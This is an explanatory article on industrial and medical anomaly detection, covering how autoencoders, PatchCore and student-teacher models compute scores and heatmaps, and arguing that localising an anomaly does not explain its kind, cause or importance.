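# Explaining what an anomaly detector has found: why showing where is often not enough in medicine and manufacturing

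## What does an anomaly detector tell its user?

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that looks for observations that depart from a normal pattern. Banks use it to catch fraudulent card payments, and network operators use it to catch intrusions. In a factory, a camera photographs each part on the line and a model picks out those that differ from good ones. In medicine, similar models search heart and brain recordings, scans and endoscopy images for signs of disease. The model computes a number for each input, called the anomaly score. Many models also produce an anomaly map (or heatmap), an overlay that colours each part of the image or signal by how far it departs from normal.

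An inspector or doctor then has to decide what to do about the part or patient. The map shows them where in the input the anomaly lies, which is called localisation. It does not identify the anomaly, give its cause or indicate whether it matters. The way a detector computes its score and map helps explain these gaps.

### What counts as an anomaly

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". They make this exact with probability. Let p⁺(x) be the probability density of normal data, so that it is high for common inputs and low for rare ones. The anomalies are then the set

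A = { x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ }

where τ is a small threshold. Nobody knows p⁺ for photographs of screws or for heartbeats, so a practical detector substitutes some score that it can compute and that should be high wherever normal data are scarce.

The definition is based on how improbable an observation is, whether or not it is harmful. Ruff and colleagues count both measurement errors and cancer patients who survive unusually long as anomalies. Context also matters, so a mean daily temperature below freezing is an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in Antarctica. In a recording over time, every reading can be within the usual range even though the sequence as a whole is unusual. For manufactured parts, the machine-vision company MVTec separates structural anomalies, such as scratches and dents, from logical ones, such as a missing component.

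### Why train on normal data

A classifier, the more familiar kind of model, learns from examples that people have labelled, some as healthy and some as a particular disease, and outputs one of those labels. To build one for factory defects, an engineer would need many labelled defects, which few factories have. Defective parts are rare, and no one can list in advance every way a part might go wrong. Labelled examples are also hard to collect. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that anomalies often coincide with critical failures or hazardous events, and mechanics usually service a machine before its faults appear in the sensor readings. Good parts and healthy machines supply data every day, so engineers fit a model to that data and treat anything that doesn't fit the model as suspect.

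The case for training only on normal data is less clear in hospitals. Diseases are also rare and varied, but healthy people differ a great deal from one another, sometimes by as much as they differ from patients. *Deep Learning for Medical Anomaly Detection* (Fernando, Gammulle and colleagues, 2020) shows an endoscopy image of a normal bowel beside one of ulcerative colitis, and the two look very similar. The paper also stresses that a medical system must not miss disease. For such reasons, it reports, medical researchers often train on labelled examples of disease. A classifier trained this way gives the user the name of a condition, which a detector trained only on normal data cannot do.

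Training on normal data also carries a risk, because the appearance of normal images can change. A new lamp above the conveyor belt or a scanner from another manufacturer alters every image slightly, and the detector may then score images of defect-free products or healthy patients as anomalous.

### Rebuilding the input

One long-standing way to get a score is to have a neural network copy its input through a bottleneck. The network, an autoencoder, has two halves. An encoder f compresses the input x into a short code z = f(x), and a decoder g rebuilds the input from the code, y = g(z). Training adjusts both halves so that y comes close to x on normal data. The code is too short to hold everything, so it ends up holding the regularities of the training set. When a scratched part comes along, the decoder tends to produce an unscratched one, and the scratch remains as a difference. With squared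 error the formulas are

mapᵢ = (xᵢ − yᵢ)²  and  score = Σᵢ mapᵢ

where i runs over the pixels. A pixel inside the scratch with brightness 0.9, rebuilt as 0.4, adds 0.25 to the score. A background pixel that the decoder reproduces to within 0.02 adds 0.0004. Decoders often blur fine detail, though, and then the outline of a sound hazelnut or the bristles of a sound toothbrush can light up as well.

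The method also works on a time series that has been divided into windows. *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (2026) describes the usual preparation, which is to rescale the sensor signal using statistics from normal operation and then divide it into overlapping windows of L readings, each starting r readings after the one before. With L = 100 and r = 10, the windows cover readings 1 to 100, 11 to 110, and so on. The autoencoder then rebuilds each window, with readings in place of pixels.

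An early and influential version comes from Malhotra, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection*. Both halves of their network are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a running state forward. The encoder's last state serves as the code, and the decoder writes the window out again from the final reading back to the first. The error at time i is e(i) = |x(i) − x′(i)|, where x′ is the rebuilt value. Some error is ordinary, so the researchers estimated the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the errors on normal recordings they had held back, and scored each moment by

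a(i) = (e(i) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(i) − μ)

For a single sensor, this reduces to ((e − μ)/σ)², the square of the number of standard deviations between the error and the average error. If errors average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, an error of 0.16 scores 9. An error of 0.04 also scores 9, since the formula scores an unusually good copy as high as an equally unusual bad one.

One of their tests used an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, split into windows of 208 readings, or about 800 milliseconds. The recording contained one anomaly, a premature ventricular contraction, which is an early beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. They set the threshold at the mean score on normal data plus one standard deviation. The detector correctly flagged the abnormal window and raised no false alarms. However, it flagged only 0.5% of the readings in that window,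 or about one of the 208.

Engineers still use the same scheme ten years later. In *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the first 85% of each simulated jet engine's life, when the engine is presumably healthy. For datasets with varying operating conditions, they subtracted from each reading the value a second model predicted for the current conditions, so that a change in conditions would not be mistaken for a fault. The detector raises an alert only if the error persists.

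### Measuring the distance to stored normal patches

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which uses a network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. PatchCore does not train a network on the parts it inspects or rebuild their images. It passes each photograph of a good part through the network and extracts a feature vector, a long list of numbers, for every small patch of the image. The vectors come from the network's middle layers because the final layers are too closely fitted to sorting everyday photographs and blur the information about position. PatchCore also averages each vector with those of its immediate neighbours, so that it includes some information about the patch's surroundings.

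All these vectors go into a memory bank. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports 784 vectors for an image of ordinary size and about 200,000 for a few hundred training images. Searching that many vectors is slow, so PatchCore keeps only a subset, repeatedly picking the vector farthest from those already picked. This keeps rare but legitimate appearances that a random sample would probably lose. Roth and colleagues discarded 99% of the bank with almost no loss of accuracy.

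When a new image arrives, PatchCore computes a vector zₚ for each patch p and finds the nearest vector m in the bank:

dₚ = minₘ ‖zₚ − m‖  and  score = maxₚ dₚ

The double bars denote straight-line distance. Because the method takes the maximum, a single strange patch is enough to flag the image as anomalous, which suits small local defects. The full method then raises the maximum if the nearest stored vector is rare among the normal ones. The 2026 variant averages over the nine nearest vectors to reduce the influence of any one unrepresentative entry in the bank. To make the map, PatchCore returns each distance to its patch's position in the grid, stretches the coarse grid to the size of the photograph and blurs it. The soft edges of a PatchCore heatmap therefore come from the stretching and blurring, and do not trace the defect's outline. Researchers have also applied the method in medicine,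 for instance in *Towards Continual Visual Anomaly Detection in the Medical Domain* (2025).

### Comparing a student with its teacher

Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019), in *Uninformed Students*, set two kinds of network against each other. The teacher has learned from a large set of natural photographs to describe the square region around each pixel by a feature vector. The students have the same architecture but start from random settings, and their only training is to reproduce the teacher's vectors on images of good parts. On normal material they match the teacher closely. On a crack they have had no practice, and their output drifts away from the teacher's. With M students, the disagreement at a given pixel is

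e = ‖ (1/M) Σᵢ Sᵢ − T ‖²

where Sᵢ is the vector predicted by student i and T is the teacher's vector after rescaling. The students, having started from different random settings, also tend to disagree among themselves on unfamiliar material. This gives a further signal, the spread of their predictions around their average S̄:

v = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖Sᵢ‖² − ‖S̄‖²

Bergmann and colleagues rescale e and v by their means and standard deviations on normal images, then add them at each pixel. These sums form the map, and the largest can serve as the score for the whole image.

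The size of the region each vector describes matters a good deal. With squares 17 pixels wide, the system outlined a small scratch on a capsule accurately but had trouble with a missing imprint. Larger squares improved the result on the imprint but worsened it on the scratch. When a defect fills only a corner of the square, the teacher's vector mostly describes defect-free material, and the students predict it well. Averaging the maps from three sizes gave the best results overall, but on images of transistors the largest squares alone did better.

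### From distances to an alarm

A toy example shows how PatchCore gets from patches to a decision. In this example, each feature vector has only two numbers, and a photograph has four patches. The memory bank holds three feature vectors: (1, 1), (4, 5) and (6, 1).

| Patch | Its vector | Nearest stored vector | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Top right | (6, 3) | (6, 1) | 2 |
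| Bottom left | (4, 5) | (4, 5) | 0 |
| Bottom right | (7, 9) | (4, 5) | 5 |

The last distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The map shows each of the four distances at its position, with the bottom right corner in the strongest colour. The largest distance, 5, is the image score.

Whether a score of 5 is high enough to stop the part depends on the threshold. Suppose five good parts score 1.5, 2.0, 2.4, 3.1 and 4.2, and four defective parts, including the one above, score 2.8, 3.9, 5.0 and 7.3.

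| Threshold | Good parts flagged (false alarms) | Defective parts passed (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| 3.5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |

No threshold removes both errors, because one defective part scores lower than two of the good ones. A plant that loses money on every scrapped part may prefer 4.5, and a clinic screening for a dangerous disease would want a threshold nearer 2.6. In practice, whoever sets the threshold often has no defective examples, which makes the choice harder than it looks in the table. A common rule uses only normal data and sets the threshold at the mean score plus some multiple of the standard deviation. The five good parts have a mean of 2.64 and a standard deviation of 0.94, so a threshold two standard deviations above the mean is about 4.5, which misses half of the defects.

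### How researchers measure detectors

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As the threshold varies, the curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged. The area equals the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The nine parts above form 20 pairs of one defective and one good part, and the defective part scores higher in 17 of them, giving an AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC measures how well the scores rank the parts, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still perform badly at a poorly chosen threshold.

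*Multi-AD* (2026), which tests one method on both medical and industrial images, reports AUROC both for whether the whole image is anomalous (image level) and for whether the map marks the right pixels (pixel level). At pixel level, correctly marking one large defect can make up for missing many small ones. Bergmann and colleagues therefore preferred per-region overlap (PRO), which counts every defect equally, whatever its size.

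The usual benchmark is MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 photographs of ten kinds of object and five kinds of surface, such as screws, pills, leather and wood. The training images show only good items. The test images include 73 types of defect, and the exact area of each defect is marked by hand. In 2021, PatchCore reached an image-level AUROC of 0.991 using a quarter of its memory bank. Even with a threshold chosen using the correct labels for the test images, which a factory would not have, it misclassified 42 of the 1,725 images.

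MVTec AD is still in standard use. For example, *Bounded AUKS* (2026), which proposes a new performance measure, tests PatchCore and its rivals on it. But scores on it are now close to the maximum. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) found in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that leading methods were often less than one percentage point apart, so they built a harder set with transparent and overlapping objects, awkward lighting and very small defects. The leading methods averaged below 60% on the region measure on this new set. De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, ran PatchCore with a newer borrowed network on both sets and got an image-level AUROC of 0.986 on the old one and 0.644 on the new. An AUROC of 0.644 means that a defective item outscores a good one in fewer than two pairs out of three. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*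 (2025) shows that maps can get worse too. Two recent detectors produce excellent maps on MVTec AD but fail on images from real production, so a user who has seen only the benchmark pictures will expect too much.

### What stays hidden, and what users do about it

People often call such detectors black boxes, meaning that the user sees the score and the map but not what in the learned model produced them. This applies even to PatchCore, whose code is public and whose central formula fits on one line. For the part with a score of 5, an engineer can trace the number to the bottom right patch and to the stored vector (4, 5). But a patch with the vector (4, 10) would also lie exactly 5 away from that stored vector, in a different direction, and would get the same colour on the map, because distance measures the size of a departure but not its kind. In a real detector the vectors have far more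 entries, and those entries have no names such as "colour" or "roughness". De Santis and colleagues note that PatchCore's distances may mix real defects with harmless changes in lighting, background or viewpoint.

An autoencoder shows the user somewhat more, because the user can compare the rebuilt image with the original and see what differs. This doesn't explain why the decoder rebuilt that region badly. There may be a crack, or just a texture that is hard to copy. The student–teacher system doesn't offer even this visual comparison, because the student and teacher outputs are vectors rather than images.

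Users over-rely on a system when they accept wrong output, and under-rely on it when they reject correct output. In the example, with the threshold at 3.5, an inspector over-relies on the detector by scrapping the good part that scores 4.2 because it was flagged, or by shipping the defective part that scores 2.8 because it was not. An inspector who passes the flagged part that scores 5.0 is under-relying. An inspector who always followed the detector would make two mistakes in nine parts, and one who always overruled it would make seven. To make fewer than two, the inspector has to work out which outputs are wrong, and novices and experts may well fail at this in different ways. The scores are little help, because the good part at 4.2 and the defective part at 3.9 are both flagged, each with a coloured patch on its map, and the good part has the higher score.

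## What does the user still not know once the anomaly has been located?

Suppose a detector that works like PatchCore checks a steel bracket with a dark spot about two millimetres across near its bolt hole. The spot pushes the score over the threshold, and the inspector sees the bracket on a screen with a red patch over the spot. The inspector doesn't yet know that the spot is a drop of cutting oil that the washing station failed to remove. A full explanation of the alarm would answer six questions.

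| Question | Answer for this bracket | Does the map give it? |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the deviation? | Just left of the bolt hole | Yes |
| Which inputs raised the score? | The image patch over the middle of the spot | Partly |
| What is different? | The steel is darker there, with the same texture | No |
| Different from which normal? | From clean brushed steel | No |
| What caused it? | Oil left over from cutting | No |
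| Does it matter? | No, because the oil wipes off | No |

An experienced inspector may be able to work out some of the missing answers by looking at the bracket, but someone without that experience won't.

The location of the deviation and the inputs that raised the score are easy to confuse, because PatchCore uses the same distances for its map and its score. Suppose the spot covers four patches, at distances of 5.0, 4.6, 4.1 and 3.8 from normal. All four appear in strong colours on the map, but only the largest distance sets the score, which would still be 5.0 if the other three fell to zero.

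For other models, researchers use attribution, which divides a model's score among its inputs to show how much each contributed. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), a guide for brain scans, warns that a pixel with a low attribution on its own can still have a large effect in combination with another pixel. It adds that an attribution map measures how much pixels affect a prediction but does not give the underlying reasons.

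### What a distance leaves out

The map can't show what is different about the spot because of the way the detector computes a distance. Let the nearest stored patch have the vector m = (6, 4), and pretend that the first number rises with brightness and the second with roughness. Two brackets arrive, one with a scuff and one with the oil stain:

scuff: z = (9, 8), z − m = (3, 4), distance = √(9 + 16) = 5

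stain: z = (1, 4), z − m = (−5, 0), distance = √(25 + 0) = 5

The scuffed patch is brighter and rougher than normal, while the stained patch is much darker but has normal roughness. Both get the same colour on the map, as does every other vector on the circle of radius 5 around m. The map shows only how far a patch is from its nearest normal neighbour, not in which direction it differs.

Detectors that rebuild the image lose the sign of the error when they square it. A pixel with brightness 0.1 that the decoder rebuilds as 0.6 adds as much to the score as one with brightness 0.9 rebuilt as 0.4, so a dark spot and a bright one can look identical on the map. The student–teacher method also squares the length of a difference between vectors, which discards the direction of that difference.

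The software computes the full difference before it takes the length, so an engineer could keep it. The squared distance can be divided among the entries. For the scuff, brightness accounts for 9/25 of it, or 36%, and roughness for 64%. For the stain, brightness accounts for all of it. These shares distinguish the two brackets, but not the stain from a patch of glare at (11, 4), whose difference is (5, 0). Keeping the signs as well would distinguish the stain from the glare. But the engineer would then have a long list of signed numbers that mean nothing to an inspector, which is why some researchers try to break the difference into features that people can name.

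### The choice of normal

A difference also depends on what the detector compares the patch with. PatchCore, by Roth and colleagues, compares each patch with the whole memory bank, regardless of where on the good parts the stored patches came from. This makes the method less sensitive to how each part lies under the camera, but the nearest match for the oil stain might then be a patch from the shadow inside the bolt hole. The stain is darker than clean steel but brighter than the shadow, and a map that shows only the distance does not show the inspector which comparison produced it. With the nine-neighbour average in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, one colour can reflect distances to as many as nine different normal patches.

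Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, show that the choice of which normal reading to compare against can reverse the explanation. They apply an attribution method called integrated gradients to readings from machines. The method draws a straight line from the anomalous reading to a normal one, called the baseline, and adds up how much of the change in the score along that line is due to each input. Suppose an anomalous reading is at (5, 5) and the machine has two normal ways of running, one at (5, 0) and one at (0, 5). The method attributes the anomaly only to the second input if the baseline is (5, 0), and only to the first if it is (0, 5). Sipple and Youssef recommend the nearest baseline because the smallest change makes the simplest explanation, but here both are 5 away, and they consider both attributions valid. They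 also prove that two baselines very close together, at the same distance from the anomaly and with the same score, give nearly the same attribution. The explanation therefore depends more on which way of running the user has in mind, such as heating or cooling, than on the exact reading chosen to represent it.

### Cause and importance

Sipple and Youssef distinguish the symptoms, which an algorithm can report, from the diagnosis, which an expert reaches by combining the symptoms with knowledge of the machine. One of their datasets comes from an office building's ventilation unit, which reports 12 readings. The unit's temperature sensor occasionally failed, and the airflow reading then rose far above its target. An attribution that identifies the airflow reading as anomalous describes the symptom correctly, but a technician who replaced the airflow sensor because of it would leave the fault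 in place.

The dark spot on the bracket is also only a symptom. Oil, a corrosion pit, a scorch mark or dirt on the camera lens could each darken the same few pixels. Sipple and Youssef represent the expert's step as a function from an attribution to a set of possible conditions, which may contain more than one.

Whether the spot matters depends on the purpose of the inspection, and the detector has no information about that. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) separates three definitions of an anomaly that people tend to treat as one: what the user wants to find, what the detector can flag, and what the explanation gives as the reason. In its example, a bank wants to find fraud. The bank's detector flags payments that are unusually large or come from new places, and the explanation for one flagged payment is that it happened at midnight. A large payment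 at midnight may still be legitimate. For the bracket, the plant wants to find parts that would fail or that a customer would send back, but PatchCore's distances take no account of loads or customers.

### The argument that locating is not explaining

These gaps support a general argument, which runs as follows.

1. To explain an alarm is to give a reason for it that rules out other reasons it might have had.
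2. A map gives each place one number, the strength of the model's response there.
3. Alarms with different reasons can have the same map.
4. A map alone therefore cannot rule those other reasons out, and locating an anomaly does not explain it.

The scuff and the stain show that two different reasons can produce the same map. A well-known example from Rudin (2018) concerns classifiers. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* discusses saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's output. A classifier can produce one map for each label. For a photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and the edges are the same whichever label the user asks about. Rudin concludes that "Saliency does not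 explain anything except where the network is looking". She adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers rarely have the chance to notice the similarity.

An anomaly detector has a single output, so it has no counterpart to the flute map. The equivalent test is to compare two parts that differ from normal in different ways, as with the scuff and the stain. Rudin also objects that many explanations of classifiers come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first and may use different evidence. Such an explanation is not faithful, meaning that it does not show what drove the output. This objection applies less well to detectors. PatchCore's map shows the same distances that produce the score, so it is close to faithful by construction. It still does not show what kind of difference the detector measured, and a more faithful map would not show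 this either.

"Because of this spot" is a reason, since it rules out that a scratch at the other end of the bracket set off the alarm. Rudin grants a similar point, that saliency maps can show which parts of an image a classifier leaves out. The map therefore explains why the alarm concerns this area and not another, but it does not explain what was unusual about the area.

In health care, the worry is that users will fill this gap themselves. *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare* (2023), a review, describes an "interpretability gap" in which heatmaps and similar methods leave people to work out what the explanation means, and people tend to read their existing beliefs into it (confirmation bias). An inspector who has been rejecting rusty brackets all morning will probably see rust under the red patch. In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer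 Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) argue that saliency maps of scans rarely separate what caused a prediction from what merely accompanied it in the data, so a doctor may see a mechanism where there is none. They call this an "illusion of interpretability" and think the risk is greatest when the coloured area matches what the doctor expected, and a map in the right place is reassuring even when the detector has used the wrong evidence.

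### An anomaly with no location

Ruff and colleagues point out that an anomaly can arise because abnormal patterns are present or because normal ones are absent. Their example of absence is an all-black image given to a detector trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits drawn in white on black. They consider highlighting satisfactory when abnormal patterns are present, but leave open what an explanation should look like when normal ones are absent.

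The obvious ways of drawing an anomaly map all fail on the black image. PatchCore, for example, would probably find a close match for every patch, because the margins of normal digits are black too. Its map would then be nearly blank, and it might not flag the image.

If the normal images are white digits on a black background and the anomaly is an all-black image, comparing it pixel by pixel with its nearest normal neighbour produces a misleading map. The distance from the black image to a digit is √(Σ bᵢ²), where bᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the digit, so the nearest digit is the one with the least white. If a thin 1 has 40 fully white pixels and an 8 has 120, the distances are about 6.3 and 11.0. The map would show the outline of a 1, and the user would conclude that a 1 was missing, although it could just as well be an 8. Colouring the entire image avoids this mistake, but an all-white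 image would get the same map.

The black image is anomalous because normal images contain a digit and it does not. This explanation refers to the whole image and has no location, so explaining an anomaly cannot be the same as locating it. The black image is stronger evidence for this than the husky and the flute, which show only that a location can be too little. However, it covers only anomalies in which something is missing. Where something abnormal is present, like the spot on the bracket, Ruff and colleagues consider highlighting sufficient, which is more than the numbered argument allows.

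### Where pointing is enough

There are good reasons to think that location is enough in many cases. A crack in a glass bottle needs no explanation once someone has pointed it out. How often this kind of help is useful depends on why people miss things, which radiologists have studied in their own work. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 60–80% of radiologists' errors are perceptual, meaning that the radiologist did not notice an abnormality that was visible in retrospect. The other 20–40% are cognitive, meaning that the radiologist saw the abnormality but misjudged it. By these figures, reliably showing radiologists where abnormalities are would address most errors.

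The evidence from eye tracking is less favourable. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an early experiment in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules (small lumps in the lung). In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In about 25%, the radiologist's gaze came within 2.8 degrees of it but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers counted as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked for longer than that and still got it wrong. A map would help most directly with the 30% and might help with the 25% by holding the radiologist's attention, but in the 45% the radiologist had already been looking at the right place.

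The two sets of figures may conflict less than they seem to. Someone who checks old reports can't tell whether the radiologist never looked at a nodule or looked and dismissed it, so they probably count both as perceptual errors. The exact split between the kinds of error is also uncertain. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that researchers have traditionally thought the three kinds were about equally common, and that the older eye-tracking data come from single flat images, whereas radiologists now often scroll through stacks of them.

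*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation of any kind of AI advice helps someone decide to the extent that it lets them check the answer. In the paper's example, a system reports that a maze has a route to the exit, which the user could confirm only by solving the maze. If the system also draws the route, the user can trace it in a few seconds. This check can confirm that a route exists but can't rule one out, because a drawn route that runs through a wall does not prove that no other route exists.

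An anomaly map is not always enough for an inspector to tell whether the detector is right. A visible crack under the red patch confirms the alarm, but if the inspector sees nothing there, the alarm may be false or the flaw may be too faint to see. If the detector has missed a flaw, the map doesn't show where to look, so the inspector would have to check the whole part.

Fok and Weld, unlike Rudin, argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the user can check the answer. Once the user confirms that a bottle is cracked, how the detector found the crack doesn't affect the decision about that bottle. Rudin is concerned with whether people should rely on the model at all, and a crack found by luck is poor evidence that the detector will work on the next thousand bottles. The two positions are compatible as long as the user doesn't treat a confirmed alarm as proof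 that the detector works.

Showing where an anomaly is can therefore be enough only if it has a location, unlike the one in the black image. The person looking must also be able to see it, and the marked area must be small enough to save them some searching. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists reviewed a classifier's heatmaps for a muscle disease and complained of "very broad and generic" highlights.

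The user must also know enough to recognise a flaw on sight. Fok and Weld say any check requires this kind of knowledge. Even in the maze example, someone who doesn't know that a route may not cross a wall can't check the route. A new inspector who has never seen a corrosion pit can look straight at one and not recognise it as a flaw.

Finally, the user has to be able to decide what to do from what they can see. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* argues that doctors need not understand every step of a network that outlines part of a heart scan, because they can check the outline by eye. They need to understand much more when the system offers a diagnosis or a prognosis. For the bracket, whether seeing the spot is enough depends on the plant's rules. If every spotted bracket goes back to the washing station, the inspector only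 has to see the spot. But if the plant wipes oily brackets and scraps corroded ones, the inspector has to know which kind of spot it is, and both kinds can have the same colour on the map.

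## When is a marked deviation on a manufactured part a defect?

An inspector who recognises a spot on a bracket as corrosion still has to decide whether to scrap the bracket. Engineers write a specification that gives the part's required dimensions, materials and finish. It also gives tolerances, the limits within which a measured value may vary, because no drill makes every hole exactly 10 mm wide. Light rust may be acceptable on a bracket that the plant is about to sandblast and paint, but not on one that it ships unpainted.

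The mark may also have nothing to do with the part's quality. *工程·新视界｜从“报警”到“判断”* (2026), a notice on the Chinese news site ScienceNet (科学网) about a review of factory inspection, lists three possible origins of a difference in appearance: a real defect, a permitted variation in the product, and the imaging conditions. On the bracket these might be a crack, a coarser brushing pattern in a new batch of steel, and the reflection of a lamp. According to the notice, judging whether a deviation affects quality also requires knowing the specification, the tolerances and the requirements of the manufacturing process. For instance, a film of oil is harmless before the part is washed but can spoil the paint if it is there afterwards.

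### Two scratches with the same colour

Suppose the specification allows scratches up to 0.05 mm deep, and a detector like PatchCore flags two scratched brackets. Both brackets score 5.0, and their scratches appear in equally strong colours. A technician then measures both scratches with a depth gauge.

| Bracket | Anomaly score | Depth of scratch | Permitted depth | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
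| A | 5.0 | 0.03 mm | 0.05 mm | Accept |
| B | 5.0 | 0.07 mm | 0.05 mm | Reject |

The two scratches can get the same score because a camera records brightness, which depends on a scratch's depth, the sharpness of its edges and the angle of the light. A shallow scratch across the light can look as dark as a deeper one along it. Any threshold that stops bracket B also stops bracket A, so adjusting the detector won't help.

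The gauge has limits too. If its readings can be wrong by 0.01 mm, a reading of 0.045 mm could come from an acceptable scratch of 0.035 mm or an unacceptable one of 0.055 mm. With a reading r, a possible error e and a limit L, the plant can be sure in two cases:

accept if r + e ≤ L

reject if r − e > L

This leaves readings above 0.04 mm and up to 0.06 mm undecided. A plant that must not ship a bad bracket will reject brackets in this range or remeasure them with a better gauge.

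### Unusual parts within tolerance

A detector learns the range in which good parts usually fall, and that range can be narrower or wider than the tolerance. Suppose a detector measures the diameter of drilled holes and flags any hole more than three standard deviations from the average. The specification allows 9.90 to 10.10 mm. With a new drill, the holes average 10.00 mm with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm. A hole of 10.06 mm is six standard deviations out, so the detector flags it although it is well within tolerance. With a worn drill, the standard deviation is 0.05 mm. A hole of 10.12 mm is then only 2.4 standard deviations out, so the detector passes it although it is too wide. The alarm about the 10.06 mm hole may still be useful, because something has probably happened to the drill, but it is not a reason to scrap the part.

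A plant could program the tolerances instead of using a detector. Bergmann (2022), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization for Visual Quality Inspection*, considers a program that measures an object's diameter in the image and rejects the object if the diameter is outside a set interval. This works for some problems, but it requires considerable expert knowledge, a new product may need an entirely new program, and the program may miss faults its designer did not foresee. A detector trained on good parts helps with such faults, so the two methods complement each other. The detector finds places to check, and the specification determines what to do about them.

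*Global Logic and Local Search* (2026) starts from the specification. It describes factory inspection as a "compliance audit", in contrast to the open-ended recognition of objects in photographs. Its system turns written specifications and pictures of normal parts into a graph of what the product should contain, then uses the graph to plan its checks. It keeps the structural checks separate from the model's visual judgement so that an engineer can see which rule the system tested.

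### Structural and logical anomalies

Many specifications also list the components a product must have, so a kit with a missing screw is defective even if every screw in it is perfect. MVTec released a benchmark for this kind of fault, MVTec LOCO (short for logical constraints), which Paul Bergmann and four colleagues introduced in *Beyond Dents and Scratches* (2022). It has 3,644 photographs of breakfast boxes, bags of screws, boxes of pushpins, splicing connectors and juice bottles. Its test set contains 575 good images, 432 with structural anomalies and 561 with logical ones.

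Bergmann defines a structural anomaly as a visual structure, in a confined region, that does not occur in the normal data. A logical anomaly violates an underlying constraint, and a method may have to relate distant parts of the image to find it. The thesis illustrates the difference with artificial images. Every normal image shows exactly one black circle at a random place on a white background. A circle with some yellow in it is a structural anomaly, and an image with two black circles is a logical one.

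Bergmann ran two detectors on these images. The student–teacher system marked the yellow but gave the two circles low scores, because it examines the image one small region at a time and each circle looks normal by itself. A variational autoencoder, which compresses the whole image into its code, marked the two circles. It also marked many places in a normal image, because it rebuilt the image slightly inaccurately. Bergmann acknowledges that the division between the two kinds of anomaly isn't always clear. For example, a juice bottle filled a little too high contains no foreign structure, but the juice appears where the training images show only air.

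Logical anomalies are closer to the specification than scratches are, because a person can state the broken rule in words. But the detector infers its rules from the training images, and a pattern in those images may not be a requirement. If a worker always put the washers into the bag before the screws, the washers might lie at the bottom of the bag in every training image. A bag with its washers on top would then deviate from normal without breaking any rule the customer cares about.

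### Where is a missing part?

In the image with two circles, either circle could be the extra one, so the anomaly has no single correct location. Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj (2025) faced this problem in *SALAD* when they created artificial anomalies to train a detector. Their system divides each photograph into its components and learns from copies in which they have pasted in or erased a component. When they add a screw to a bag of screws, they consider it ill-posed to ask exactly where the anomaly is, and they mark every region that contains that type of component.

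A missing part is even harder to mark. If a box has one compartment for each pushpin, an empty compartment shows roughly where the missing pin should be, but the pin could have lain anywhere inside it. If nuts lie loose in a bag, a missing nut could have been almost anywhere in the bag.

This causes trouble for the usual measure of localisation, per-region overlap (PRO). *The MVTec 3D-AD Dataset for Unsupervised 3D Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2021) gives the formula as

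PRO = (1/K) Σₖ |P ∩ Cₖ| / |Cₖ|

where P is the set of pixels that the detector marks, Cₖ is the k-th region that the annotators marked, K is the number of such regions, and the vertical bars count pixels. If the annotators mark the whole empty compartment, a map that covers an area the size of one pin gets a poor result, even though one pin is all that is missing.

MVTec LOCO therefore uses the saturated per-region overlap, or sPRO. As *SAM-LAD* (2024) describes it, the measure stops rising once the overlap reaches a set size, and the dataset supplies these sizes. With sₖ for the size required in region k, the formula becomes

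sPRO = (1/K) Σₖ min( |P ∩ Cₖ| / sₖ , 1 )

Suppose the compartment covers 4,000 pixels and a pin covers 1,000, so that sₖ = 1,000.

| Pixels marked inside the compartment | PRO | sPRO |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 |

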